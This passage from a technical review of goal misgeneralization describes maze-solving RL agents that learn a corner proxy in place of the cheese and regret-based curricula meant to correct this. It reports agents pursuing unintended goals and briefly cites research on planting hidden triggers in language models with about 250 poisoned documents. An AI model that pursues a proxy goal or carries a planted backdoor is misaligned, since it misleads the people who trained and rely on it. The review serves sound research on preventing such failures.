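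The share therefore can't be all that matters. At 0.1%, the longest run included about 11,700 proxy-breaking mazes, close to the 15,600 in the original run at 1%. At 0.01%, a run of that length would include only about 1,170, fewer than the 1,600 that proved too few at 0.1%. We would expect both the success and the failures if the mouse needed several thousand proxy-breaking mazes, whatever their share.

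The researchers describe the benefit of longer training as slight, but they didn't train long enough at the lower shares to test this fairly. At a 0.01% share, a mouse would need about 20 billion steps to encounter 15,600 proxy-breaking mazes. A run of 200 million steps took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 20 billion would take a little under three days.

Theory also gives some reason to expect the number of proxy-breaking examples needed to stay roughly constant as their share changes. In Qiu and colleagues' analysis, the proxy multiplies the speed of learning the intended rule by 4α(1 − α), which is nearly proportional to the share α when α is small. A tenfold smaller share therefore requires roughly tenfold longer training, but about the same number of proxy-breaking examples. Under Elliott and colleagues' formula for an idealized learner, a tenfold smaller share raises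 the total rounds needed from 10,000 to 128,000, but the number of proxy-breaking rounds by only 28%.

The number of proxy-breaking examples needed isn't always constant, though. Chiang's single-layer network needed 1,420 steps when the misleading cue was wrong 25% of the time and 3,680 when it was wrong 4% of the time. Multiplying steps by share gives 355 and 147, so the network needed fewer than half as many proxy-breaking examples at the smaller share, even though it took more steps.

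With a fixed dataset, the share can matter even when the number stays the same. Sagawa and colleagues' large network improved when they deleted some of the common kinds of celebrity photograph without adding any pictures of blond men, probably because the network had been memorizing the exceptions. Memorizing is of little use to a mouse that always gets new mazes, so the number of examples may matter more for it.

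A designer who can generate levels should still raise the share of proxy-breaking mazes first, because replacing ambiguous mazes with them takes almost no extra compute. Doubling their number by training for longer doubles the compute.

### Planting an association takes few examples

Research on planted associations also suggests that a small number of examples can be enough to teach a network an association. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added an artificial pattern to a handful of training pictures of one class, and the networks learned to associate the pattern with that class. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every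 size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

We can't tell from these numbers how many examples it takes to displace a proxy. A planted trigger doesn't appear in the ordinary text, so every document that contains it supports the association. Adding ordinary text lowers the share of poisoned documents without adding evidence against that association.

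The corner, by contrast, is in every maze, so proxy-breaking mazes have to weaken a rule that nearly all the others reinforce. The ambiguous mazes reinforce it less once the mouse handles them well. This may be why the number of examples needed could be roughly constant for a proxy too, but much higher than for a planted trigger.

### How far does the target have to move?

All the counts so far give every proxy-breaking example equal weight, but the mouse may learn something different when the cheese is two squares from the corner than when it is at the opposite end of the maze.

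Shah and colleagues trained agents in CoinRun with the coin placed at random within a range that always ended at the far right of the level. Agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% learned to collect coins anywhere. The researchers conclude that even mild diversity in the coin's position produces the intended goal. Their results are averages over ten training runs, each tested for 1,000 rounds.

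The share of training levels with a displaced coin was also very high in this experiment. The coin's position varied in steps of a tenth of the level's length, so a coin in the rightmost 20% could be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. If these positions were equally likely, about two-thirds of the training levels had a displaced coin. Widening the range also increased the share, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that a narrow range can be enough when displaced coins are common.

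In a maze, a narrow range of cheese positions worked much less well. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions made the agent better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner no longer predicted the cheese's position perfectly. Once the region covers more than a few squares, the cheese is outside the corner itself in most training mazes.

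One explanation is that these mazes break one proxy but not a similar one. If the cheese is always within a few squares of the corner, "go to the corner and stay there" fails, but "go to the upper right and look around" still works. A designer who counted mazes with cheese outside the corner would find a high share of proxy-breaking examples, though almost none of them would break the second proxy. The share α always depends on which proxy the designer is checking.

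The difference from CoinRun may come from what the agent sees. CoinRun's view moves with the agent, so a coin near the end of the level looks much like a coin in the middle. In the maze, the agent sees the whole layout from a fixed viewpoint, so cheese in the lower left appears in a part of the picture where it never appeared in training. This may make it easier for a network to generalize to new positions in CoinRun than in the maze. Neither group tested this explanation.

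Abdel Sadek and colleagues came closest to separating variety from share. They mixed ordinary corner mazes with mazes where the cheese was somewhere in a square region around the corner, and varied the region's width. They tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Mice trained with domain randomization scored poorly at every width, which suggests that the share of mazes with the wider placement was too small for that method, so the test can't show how much variety it needs. Mice trained with some regret-based curricula, which showed them these mazes more often, did learn to find cheese elsewhere. A narrow range of cheese positions can therefore be enough in a maze too, if the mouse sees it often.

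A better test would start with a share at which domain randomization works when the cheese can be placed anywhere, such as 10% or more in Cheese in the Corner, then keep that share fixed while narrowing the region where the cheese can appear. This would show how much of the benefit depends on variety.

### More variety in the wrong place

Variety helps only if it includes situations where the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour. Shah and colleagues show this with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of simple sums with exactly two unknown letters, such as j + o − 6. In each example, the computer prompts the user for the value of each letter and then gives the answer.

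Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When a sum had no unknowns, it asked unnecessary questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question. Examples with one or three unknowns would have made the prompt more varied, but they fit this rule as well as the original ones do. To rule it out, the designer would have needed an example with no unknowns.

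The same problem can arise with examples that do break the proxy. In Lovering and colleagues' English tasks, adding more proxy-breaking sentences of the same kind would not have stopped a model from requiring both features.

More training can't easily make up for a missing kind of situation either. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent moves around a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the next monster that attacks, so it is useful only while monsters remain.

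Agents trained in 25-step rounds almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step rounds. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, or about 120 million short rounds, and its performance had stopped improving. The training did contain some evidence against the wrong goal, since apples earned points and shields never did.

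Agents trained in rounds of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained in rounds of 200. They had often been in a world without monsters, where collecting shields wastes time. Again, the longer rounds increased both the variety of situations and the share in which the two goals differ. But the agents trained in rounds of 25 steps show that a wrong goal can remain after an enormous amount of training when the situations that would correct it are too rare.

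### Do early goals survive later training?

A designer may discover the proxy only after training has finished, and then add proxy-breaking examples in a second stage. By then, the model may already have a firm goal. Brown and Young studied how such a goal affects later learning in agents trained to reach coloured shapes in small mazes.

They trained 12 agents, each on a different combination of colour and shape. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of eight second goals, which gave 96 two-stage agents. They tested each agent's preferences on 276 pairs of objects.

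Agents trained on one target and then another continued to favour features of the first, even when the second didn't have them. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young's model explains why. In the model, an object is worth the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the current target's features until the target is worth a certain amount. In a simplified version, all features start at 0 and change at the same rate, and training stops when the target is worth 1. Suppose the agent trains on a red cross and then on a red diamond.

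| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on the red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At the start of the second stage, the red diamond is already worth 0.5 because it is red. The two features share the missing 0.5 equally, so "diamond" ends up at 0.25, half of what it would have reached without the first stage. The red cross is now worth 1.25 and the red diamond only 1, so the agent would prefer its old target to the one it has just trained on. Psychologists see a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

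In this example, the value of "cross" never falls, because the agent never sees the old target during the second stage. Brown and Young also derived what happens when the maze contains both the new target and an unrewarded object. Write p for the probability that the agent goes to the new target and q for the probability that it goes to the other object. Leaving out a factor that reaches zero when training is complete, the values change by

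p × [(1 − p) × features of the new target − q × features of the other object].

A maze is a proxy-breaking example when its unrewarded object is the old target. The second term then lowers the value of the old target's features, and by more when the agent often chooses that target. To correct a goal, a designer should therefore put the old and new targets in the same maze but in different places. Training on the new target alone may leave the old preference intact.

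The p in front of the brackets makes a late correction harder, because an agent that almost never goes to the new target changes very little, however many proxy-breaking mazes it sees. The same can happen to a mouse that runs to the corner so reliably that it rarely finds the cheese. It should help to add proxy-breaking mazes before this habit becomes strong, and to place some of the cheese near the mouse's usual route.

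Brown and Young tested the model on 190 more agents trained in mazes with an unrewarded object. A version fitted only to agents trained without such objects predicted the new agents' preferences nearly as accurately as the full model fitted the whole dataset. This supports the formula, although they didn't test it on mixtures with different shares of proxy-breaking mazes.

### Is it too late to add them at the end?

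The order of training had a smaller effect than these examples might suggest. Brown and Young compared their model with one that treated both stages as simultaneous and one that used only the last stage. When an agent clearly preferred one of two objects, their model identified the preferred one 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% for the version without order and 77.3% for the version with only the last stage. The first stage therefore mattered, but knowing that it came first added little accuracy. They suggest that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

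Late examples can therefore still help, and some language models recovered quickly with corrective training, in one case after about 140 examples. But Brown and Young trained their agents in at most two stages of equal length, and a short correction after a very long first stage could be less effective.

Timing is also hard to separate from share. Suppose a designer has 15,600 proxy-breaking mazes for a run of 200 million steps. Spread evenly, they make up 1% of the mazes throughout. If the designer saves them for the last tenth of training, they make up 10% of the mazes in that period. That share worked in Cheese in the Corner, but there it was present from the start. If the designer saves them for the very end, they make up all of the last 61 of about 6,100 batches.

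The last option gives the strongest correction but could damage other behaviour. In Keys and Chests, mice trained only on proxy-breaking mazes did badly on ambiguous ones. Mixing in some ambiguous mazes would reduce this risk. The maze experiments kept the share constant throughout domain randomization, so they can't show which of the three schedules works best.

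## How can a curriculum find proxy-breaking levels that nobody has labelled?

A designer who suspects that the mouse will learn to run to the corner can add mazes with the cheese elsewhere. But the designer often doesn't know which proxy a policy has learned, or which of a million generated mazes would expose it. A regret-based curriculum doesn't need this information, because it keeps training the policy on the levels where its score is furthest below the best achievable score. If the policy pursues a proxy, many of those levels will be proxy-breaking.

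### Which mazes have high regret?

Regret on a level θ is the best achievable score minus the score of the current policy π:

G(π, θ) = max V(·, θ) − V(π, θ).

Suppose the mouse always takes a shortest route to the corner and stays there, and the cheese is 20 steps from its starting point.

| Maze | Best score | Corner-seeker's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
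| Cheese elsewhere, off the mouse's route | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese elsewhere, on the mouse's route | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret measures what this particular mouse loses, so it is 0 in the third maze. That maze is still proxy-breaking by the formal definition, because another perfect corner-seeker could take a route that misses the cheese.

Regret on a distribution of levels is the average regret over its levels, so the corner-seeker's regret stays small as long as mazes of the second kind are rare.

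High regret identifies proxy-breaking mazes only after the mouse has learned to navigate. At first the mouse moves at random, so its regret is high in nearly every solvable maze. Once it reliably reaches the corner, its regret falls to about 0 on ambiguous mazes but stays high on proxy-breaking ones.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the share

Domain randomization trains a policy to maximize its average score, and a policy with the wrong goal can come close to that maximum if proxy-breaking levels are rare. Minimax regret training instead aims to minimize the policy's worst-case regret. An algorithm called the adversary searches for the distribution of levels on which the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on that distribution.

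Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this objective rules out costly wrong goals. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average score after deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of levels it meets there. The proof is short:

1. The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can act optimally in every maze. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
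2. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels.
3. The deployment distribution is one of those distributions.
4. Since one policy can be optimal everywhere, regret on a distribution equals the best average score minus the policy's average score. The policy's shortfall after deployment is therefore at most ε.

The share α doesn't appear in this argument. With ε at 0.01, the corner-seeker is disqualified by a single maze with reachable cheese off the mouse's route, because its worst-case regret is then about 0.98. Conversely, any policy that scores within ε of the best on *every* possible distribution has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum.

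The theorem guarantees the agent's score, but the agent could still have learned the wrong goal. For example, a mouse that always touches the corner before fetching the cheese loses about 1% of its reward if the detour takes ten steps, so an ε of 0.01 would allow this habit in mazes where the detour is short.

### What the guarantee assumes

The adversary has to be nearly optimal. If it finds levels whose regret is within δ of the true maximum, the guaranteed bound on the shortfall grows from ε to ε + δ. An adversary that never finds a proxy-breaking maze measures a regret of 0 for the corner-seeker when the true maximum is 0.98, so δ is 0.98 and the guarantee is almost worthless. α isn't in the theorem, but it still matters in practice because rare levels are harder to find.

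The designer must also be able to train on every kind of level that the policy will encounter. If the generator can only put cheese in the corner, the adversary cannot find a level that breaks the proxy. The reward must be correct on the rare levels too, since the curriculum will concentrate training on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and note that rewards may well be wrong in such unusual cases.

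Finally, the proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can happen when it can't. Two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong side earns −1. The agent can do no better than guess, for an average of 0, so its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. The other mazes are ordinary ones with a reward of 0.9, so their regret can't exceed 0.9. An ideal adversary ends up selecting only the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

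The curriculum would miss the proxy-breaking mazes if they were among the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues propose holding the agent's behaviour fixed in situations that can arise in the T-mazes, then starting a new adversary on the remaining levels, and repeating. The mouse in the maze experiments doesn't have this problem because it sees the full grid.

### From a second agent to a buffer of levels

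Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced regret-based curricula in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They were trying to train agents to solve unfamiliar mazes, not studying wrong goals. In their approach, the designer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of the walls and goal, and an algorithm chooses the values. The minimax regret rule comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's earlier work on decisions under uncertainty.

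Dennis and colleagues also proved a result that applies to the mouse. Suppose every success is worth much more than any failure, and values differ little among successes and among failures. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects such a policy. In the cheese maze, reaching the cheese is worth between 0.88 and 1 and missing it is worth 0, which satisfies the condition on values.

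The PAIRED method uses three networks, one that builds mazes and two agents that try to solve them. It estimates regret as the second agent's best score over several attempts minus the first agent's average score. Training rewards the builder and the second agent for making this difference large. An unsolvable maze gives both agents 0, so the builder gets no reward for it. In a hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, while agents trained with domain randomization never did.

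Using a second agent to estimate the mouse's regret could be unreliable. If both agents learned to run to the corner, both would score 0 on a proxy-breaking maze, so the estimated regret would also be 0. Training a network to build good levels is also difficult.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) used a simpler algorithm that generates levels at random, stores them and more often replays those that seem most useful. It originally scored levels by the size of the critic's errors in predicting future reward. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) replaced this score with estimates of regret and stopped updating the policy on newly generated levels.

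The reason for the second change, which looks wasteful, is a bound on worst-case regret. Let p be the fraction of training that uses levels chosen for high regret, with the rest chosen at random. If scores run from 0 to 1 and training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the level selection can improve by changing alone, worst-case regret is within 2(1 − p) of the minimum. This bound is 0 at p = 1, but at p = 0.5 it is 1, which guarantees nothing. Jiang and colleagues stress that they didn't prove that training reaches an equilibrium. In their maze tests, though, curating random levels was already doing better well before 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion.

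### Sample, score, keep, replay

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the improved algorithm, robust prioritized level replay, on the wrong-goal problem. It keeps a buffer of 4,096 mazes and works as follows:

1. It samples 256 new mazes from the training mixture.
2. The mouse plays each of them for 128 steps, without any change to its network, and the algorithm estimates its regret.
3. The algorithm keeps the mazes with the highest estimates, dropping lower-scoring ones from the buffer to make room.
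4. In a replay cycle, it picks 256 mazes from the buffer, favouring high estimates. The mouse trains on these with PPO, and the algorithm updates their estimates.

The algorithm picks at random whether the next cycle samples or replays mazes. Runs averaged two sampling cycles for each replay cycle. Only replay counts as training, so a run of 200 million training steps had about 6,100 replay cycles and 12,200 sampling cycles. The algorithm sampled about 3.1 million random mazes, twice as many as domain randomization used, and a run in either cheese task took about twice as long.

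The algorithm never checks where the cheese is. The labels "ambiguous" and "proxy-breaking" serve only to build the training mixture and analyse the results.

### Four mazes among 4,096

Suppose 0.1% of training mazes are proxy-breaking. A buffer filled at random would then hold about four of them. If the algorithm drew from the buffer uniformly, it would pick one about 0.1% of the time, the same as in domain randomization.

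Instead, the algorithm ranks the mazes by estimated regret and gives each a weight of

(1/rank)^(1/T),

where the temperature T controls how strongly it favours the top of the ranking. Some draws go to the mazes that have waited longest since their last replay, because an old estimate may no longer fit the current policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set T to 0.1 and used this second rule for 10% of the probability.

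With T at 0.1, the exponent is 10. The top maze has a weight of 1, the second 1/1,024 and the third about 1/59,000. If the four proxy-breaking mazes have the highest estimates and all mazes have waited equally long, the chances are:

| How the algorithm draws a maze | Chance of a proxy-breaking maze |
|---|---|
| Uniformly from the buffer | 0.1% |
| By rank, T = 1 | 21% |
| By rank, T = 0.1 | 90% |

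Almost all of the 90% goes to the maze at the top. When the mouse learns to find the cheese there, that maze's regret falls and another maze takes its place. These chances are for a single draw, so an implementation that never repeats a maze within a batch would spread its choices much more widely.

Such steep weights are risky if the ranking is wrong. If 50 difficult ambiguous mazes had slightly higher estimates than the four proxy-breaking ones, then until the mouse improved on the difficult mazes, the chance of drawing one of the four at T = 0.1 would fall to about 0.01%, which is lower than with uniform drawing. At T = 1, it would still be almost 0.8%. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses the same kind of replay for traffic scenarios, also reports that a higher temperature spreads replay more evenly.

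The buffer's contents can also change over time. At this share, about one sampling cycle in four will include a new proxy-breaking maze, which can displace an ambiguous maze that has little regret. But at an average of 0.256 proxy-breaking mazes per cycle, finding 4,096 of them would take 16,000 cycles, more than the whole run contains.

### Copying rare mazes with small changes

The second algorithm, ACCEL, adds an editing step to the procedure above. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. After each replay cycle, ACCEL makes small random changes to the mazes the mouse has just played, estimates the mouse's regret on the edited mazes and keeps those with high estimates.

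Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied 12 edits at a time. In Cheese in the Corner, each edit added a wall, removed a wall or moved the mouse's starting point. No edit moved the cheese, so if it was outside the corner in the original maze, it was also outside the corner in the edited copy. If 90% of replayed mazes were proxy-breaking, one round of editing could produce about 230 more, and fewer than 20 rounds could fill the buffer. These figures are a best case, since some edits will wall off the cheese or lower the regret in other ways, but copying can still be much faster than waiting for new examples.

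ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. This usually holds when an edit adds a wall, which might lengthen the route to the cheese by a few steps. It fails when an edit moves the cheese out of the corner, because a corner-seeking agent's regret then jumps from 0 to nearly 1. An ambiguous maze's regret therefore doesn't indicate whether one edit would make the maze proxy-breaking.

Parker-Holder and colleagues did let edits move the goal in their original mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded such edits from their main experiments, since otherwise ACCEL could have created proxy-breaking mazes whatever the value of α. They also built three versions for comparison:

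- One ends every set of edits by moving the cheese to a random place.
- Another ends by placing it randomly with probability α and in the corner otherwise. At α = 0.1%, this turns nearly every edited copy of a proxy-breaking maze back into an ambiguous one.
- The third makes each edit a relocation of this second kind with probability 1/12, so about 35% of edited mazes keep their cheese where it was.

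The choice of edits therefore depends on what the designer thinks might vary after deployment. A designer who never thinks of moving the cheese won't include that edit.

### The best score so far, or an exact solver

To calculate regret, the algorithm needs the best achievable score on each level, which it usually can't know. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared a practical estimate with an ideal one.

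The ideal version solves each maze exactly. In the cheese tasks, a standard algorithm finds the length of the shortest path to the cheese, which determines the best score. Keys and Chests is harder because the best collection order depends on the layout. The solver tries all 21,600 sequences of three keys and three chests in which no chest is opened without a key. This is feasible only because the mazes are small and the researchers know the rules exactly.

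The practical version estimates regret as the mouse's highest score so far on a maze minus its latest average score there. This estimate can be 0 for the mazes that the curriculum most needs to find. If a corner-seeking mouse has never found the cheese in a maze, its highest and latest average scores are both 0. The true regret is close to 1, but the algorithm can't distinguish this maze from one where walls make the cheese unreachable.

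An early success can prevent this. Suppose the mouse found the cheese while it was still wandering at random and scored 0.95. If the maze stays in the buffer, the maze's estimated regret rises to 0.95 once the mouse starts running straight to the corner. For a new maze with no earlier scores, the estimate rises above 0 only after the mouse succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, which a confident corner-seeker rarely does. In Keys and Chests, a high score by luck is even less likely, because the mouse has to find several scarce chests.

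Earlier estimates use the critic, which can make the same mistake as the policy. One of them, positive value loss, averages how much the reward exceeded the critic's prediction and counts any shortfall as 0. If the mouse's critic predicted reward at the corner with or without cheese, much as the CoinRun critic did at the end of the level, an empty corner would produce a shortfall and the maze would score 0. The original version of prioritized level replay counted errors in both directions, so it would have given this maze a higher score. No published experiment seems to have compared the two methods on an agent that learned the wrong goal.

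*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) makes the related criticism that positive value loss matches regret poorly because it favours situations where the agent does better than expected. It recommends estimates based on the best score so far, but notes that these need enough attempts on each level.

### Why not choose the levels with the lowest scores?

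A designer who trains on the lowest-scoring mazes to avoid estimating regret could select unsolvable mazes along with proxy-breaking ones. The corner-seeker scores 0 on both kinds, and every other policy also scores 0 on an unsolvable maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this objective permits the wrong goal. It selects the policy with the best score on its worst levels. If the generator can make even one unsolvable maze, every policy has a worst score of 0, so all policies tie, including the corner-seeker and a mouse that never moves. More generally, once a policy does as well as possible on the hardest level, the objective doesn't reward it for scoring higher than that anywhere else. If every maze were solvable and the longest route to the cheese took 100 steps, the objective would guarantee a score of about 0.91 in every maze. That could rule out the corner-seeker but would still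 allow long detours.

They also tested this by replacing the regret estimate in both algorithms with the negative of the latest score. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes soon filled about 80% of the buffer at most values of α, although only 18% of randomly generated ambiguous mazes are unsolvable. The proportion fell to about 50% when proxy-breaking mazes, which are less often unsolvable, were most common. Mice trained this way performed badly even on ambiguous mazes. The researchers suspect that the mice hardly ever got a reward during training and so had nothing to learn from.

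Two other experiments show the same failure. When Dennis and colleagues trained a network to build mazes that minimized the agent's score, it built mazes with unreachable goals. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) selected levels by failure rate in a simulated robot navigation task. This worked well when they allowed only solvable levels, where failure rate is close to regret, but badly when they included unsolvable ones. If the designer can recognize unsolvable levels and remove them in advance, failure rate may therefore be a reasonable substitute for regret in tasks with a simple notion of success.

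### Levels that the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues also found that common regret estimates may not measure regret. They compared the estimates with the agent's success rate on 2,500 levels of the robot task, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. An estimate based on the best score so far and the critic's predictions tended to rise slightly with success. Positive value loss was noisy enough to give high priority to many levels the agent had already mastered. They suspect that the critic's predictions were poor because the robot saw only a little of its surroundings.

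As an alternative, they selected levels by learnability, defined as

p × (1 − p).

The first factor in learnability is the chance that the agent has a successful attempt to learn from, and the second is how much it can still improve. Learnability peaks when the agent succeeds half the time. With the default settings, the algorithm periodically tests 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability and trains the agent on an equal mixture of these and new random levels. Agents trained this way were more robust on their worst levels than agents trained with existing regret-based methods.

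Learnability has a serious weakness for correcting a wrong goal, because it gives low scores to proxy-breaking mazes that the mouse rarely solves. A proxy-breaking maze that the mouse never solves has a learnability of 0, although its regret is nearly 1. If the mouse finds the cheese 5% of the time, learnability is 0.0475, which is less than the 0.09 of an ambiguous maze that it solves 90% of the time. However, the mouse would learn little anyway from training on a maze where it never finds the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that learnability might still help against wrong goals, but they know of no experiment that tests this.

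Newer methods mostly change how the algorithm scores or generates levels:

- *TRACED* (2025) adds to the regret estimate a measure of how much practice on one level helps with others.
- *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) selects tasks and levels together, in pairs.
- *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the network's weights.
- *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* has a network build each part of a level only when the agent comes to see it.

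Their stated concern is mainly to make agents more capable, so it isn't clear which of them would be best at exposing a proxy.

Prioritized level replay is also currently used to choose reinforcement learning tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) ranks tasks with T = 1, so the top task is twice as likely to be chosen as the second, and reserves 5% of the probability for tasks that have gone longest without being chosen. It trains without a critic and instead compares the rewards of a group of attempts at the same task. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the group counts as 0 in the task's score. A task on which every attempt follows the proxy and fails therefore gets the same low priority as one on which every attempt succeeds, until at least one attempt succeeds by chance.

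## How well have such curricula prevented the wrong goal?

In the main published test, regret-based curricula usually taught the mouse the intended goal with far fewer proxy-breaking mazes than domain randomization, which draws mazes at random. The most successful curriculum worked even when only one training maze in 100,000 broke the proxy. But in the task with keys and chests, a version of that curriculum that differed only in how it measured regret did worse than domain randomization.

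Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran this test in their three maze tasks. They compared domain randomization with four curricula, which paired each of two algorithms (prioritized level replay and ACCEL) with each of two measures of regret: the practical estimate from the mouse's best score so far and the exact value from a solver. They tried each method at shares from 0.001% to 10%, and at 0 and 100% for comparison. Every method got the same number of training steps.

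| Task | Runs per setting | Share needed with domain randomization | Results with curricula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 8 | about 10% | all four work at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | 3 | about 1% | below 0.1%, most do better than domain randomization with 7.5 times as many training steps |
| Keys and Chests | 5 | about 10% | ACCEL works at 0.001% with exact regret, but does worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

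ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share of proxy-breaking examples above zero. Prioritized level replay with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the four curricula, although in Keys and Chests ACCEL did worse with the same estimates.

### How much more often did the mouse play proxy-breaking mazes?

In both cheese tasks, all four curricula selected proxy-breaking mazes more often than they appeared in the training mixture. In Keys and Chests, only the two curricula that used exact regret did.

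In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization needs about 10% of training mazes to be proxy-breaking. To match that share, a curriculum would have to make these mazes about ten times as frequent if they start at 1%, and 10,000 times as frequent if they start at 0.001%. A smaller increase might be enough, because a curriculum picks mazes that the mouse is currently failing, while random draws include mazes that it already solves or that are impossible to solve.

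The curricula selected fewer proxy-breaking mazes as such mazes became a smaller share of the training mixture, and each curriculum failed below some threshold. For ACCEL with exact regret, that threshold is between 0 and 0.001%. The theorem about minimax regret has no such threshold, but these algorithms can only select from mazes they have sampled or edited.

Making the proxy more prominent, by adding channels that marked the dish, made domain randomization much more likely to produce the wrong goal but made little difference with the curricula. They selected proxy-breaking mazes about equally often regardless of the number of channels. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese and dish are apart, however strongly its network responds to the dish.

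### What can a mouse learn from 16 mazes?

When 0.001% of sampled mazes are proxy-breaking, ACCEL and domain randomization each sample about 16 of them during a run in Cheese in the Corner. Domain randomization shows each one to the mouse once, among about 1.6 million other mazes. ACCEL can also replay them and make edited copies.

Its edits change the walls and the mouse's starting point but never move the cheese, so the mouse trains with the cheese in at most about 16 places outside the corner. With exact regret, the mouse still learned to find cheese placed at random. Apparently, a few cheese positions can be enough if the mouse encounters them often and in many different layouts.

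Prioritized level replay samples twice as many random mazes as ACCEL, so it should find about 31 proxy-breaking ones. But it can only replay them unchanged, which gives the mouse less variety to learn from. This probably explains much of ACCEL's advantage when proxy-breaking mazes are very rare.

### Why did ACCEL fail in Keys and Chests?

ACCEL's ability to copy mazes is harmful if it copies the wrong ones. In Keys and Chests, the estimated regret was often too low on proxy-breaking mazes. The following example shows how this could happen to a mouse that collects too many keys, with the small penalty for delay left out:

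1. In a new maze with ten keys and three chests, the mouse spends most of its 128 steps collecting keys and opens one chest. It could have opened three, so its true regret is 2.
2. The round lasts until the mouse has opened three chests or used up all 128 steps. The algorithm also plays each new maze for 128 steps, so this mouse gets only one attempt. Its best score and its average score are both 1, and the estimated regret is 0.
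3. In an ambiguous maze with three keys and ten chests, the mouse once opened three chests but now averages 2.5. The estimated regret is 0.5.
4. The algorithm keeps the ambiguous maze and drops the proxy-breaking one. The mouse then trains in a maze where keys are scarce and collecting all of them is useful.
5. ACCEL edits the ambiguous maze. It can move walls, keys and chests but can't change how many keys and chests there are, so every copy is also ambiguous. The copies with high estimates enter the buffer and push out other mazes.

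As these steps repeat, the mouse sees fewer and fewer mazes that could correct its goal, whereas domain randomization would keep their share constant.

The same estimate works better in Cheese in the Corner than in Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, one lucky step onto the cheese gives a near-maximum score, while in Keys and Chests that takes three keys and three chests in one round.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the failure "appears" to be caused by these biased estimates. The main evidence is that ACCEL succeeded at the same task, with the same edits, when it used exact regret. Estimated regret harmed prioritized level replay less, probably because all its new mazes come from the training mixture. In ACCEL, half of the new candidates are edited copies of mazes it has already selected.

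Suggested remedies include training a separate network to find the best achievable score, or using the critic's predictions. Either might fail if it makes the same mistake as the mouse.

### Can edits supply what the training data lack?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the main version of ACCEL, which never moves the cheese, with the three versions that can. The table shows what each version does in Cheese in the Corner. In the table's third column, 0.1% of the training mazes are proxy-breaking, and ACCEL edits 100 mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

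| Version | How edits affect the cheese | Copies with cheese outside the corner | Able to create such mazes at α = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (main version) | never move it | 100 | no |
| Binomial | each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of placing it again, in the corner or elsewhere, with the same odds as the training mixture | about 35 | no |
| Constant | the last edit always places it again, with the same odds as the training mixture | about 0.1 | no |
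| Unrestricted | the last edit always moves it to a random place | about 99 | yes |

The other tasks use equivalent edits. In Cheese on a Dish, the edits move the dish and then place the cheese either on it or separately. In Keys and Chests, they switch the maze between three keys with ten chests and ten keys with three chests.

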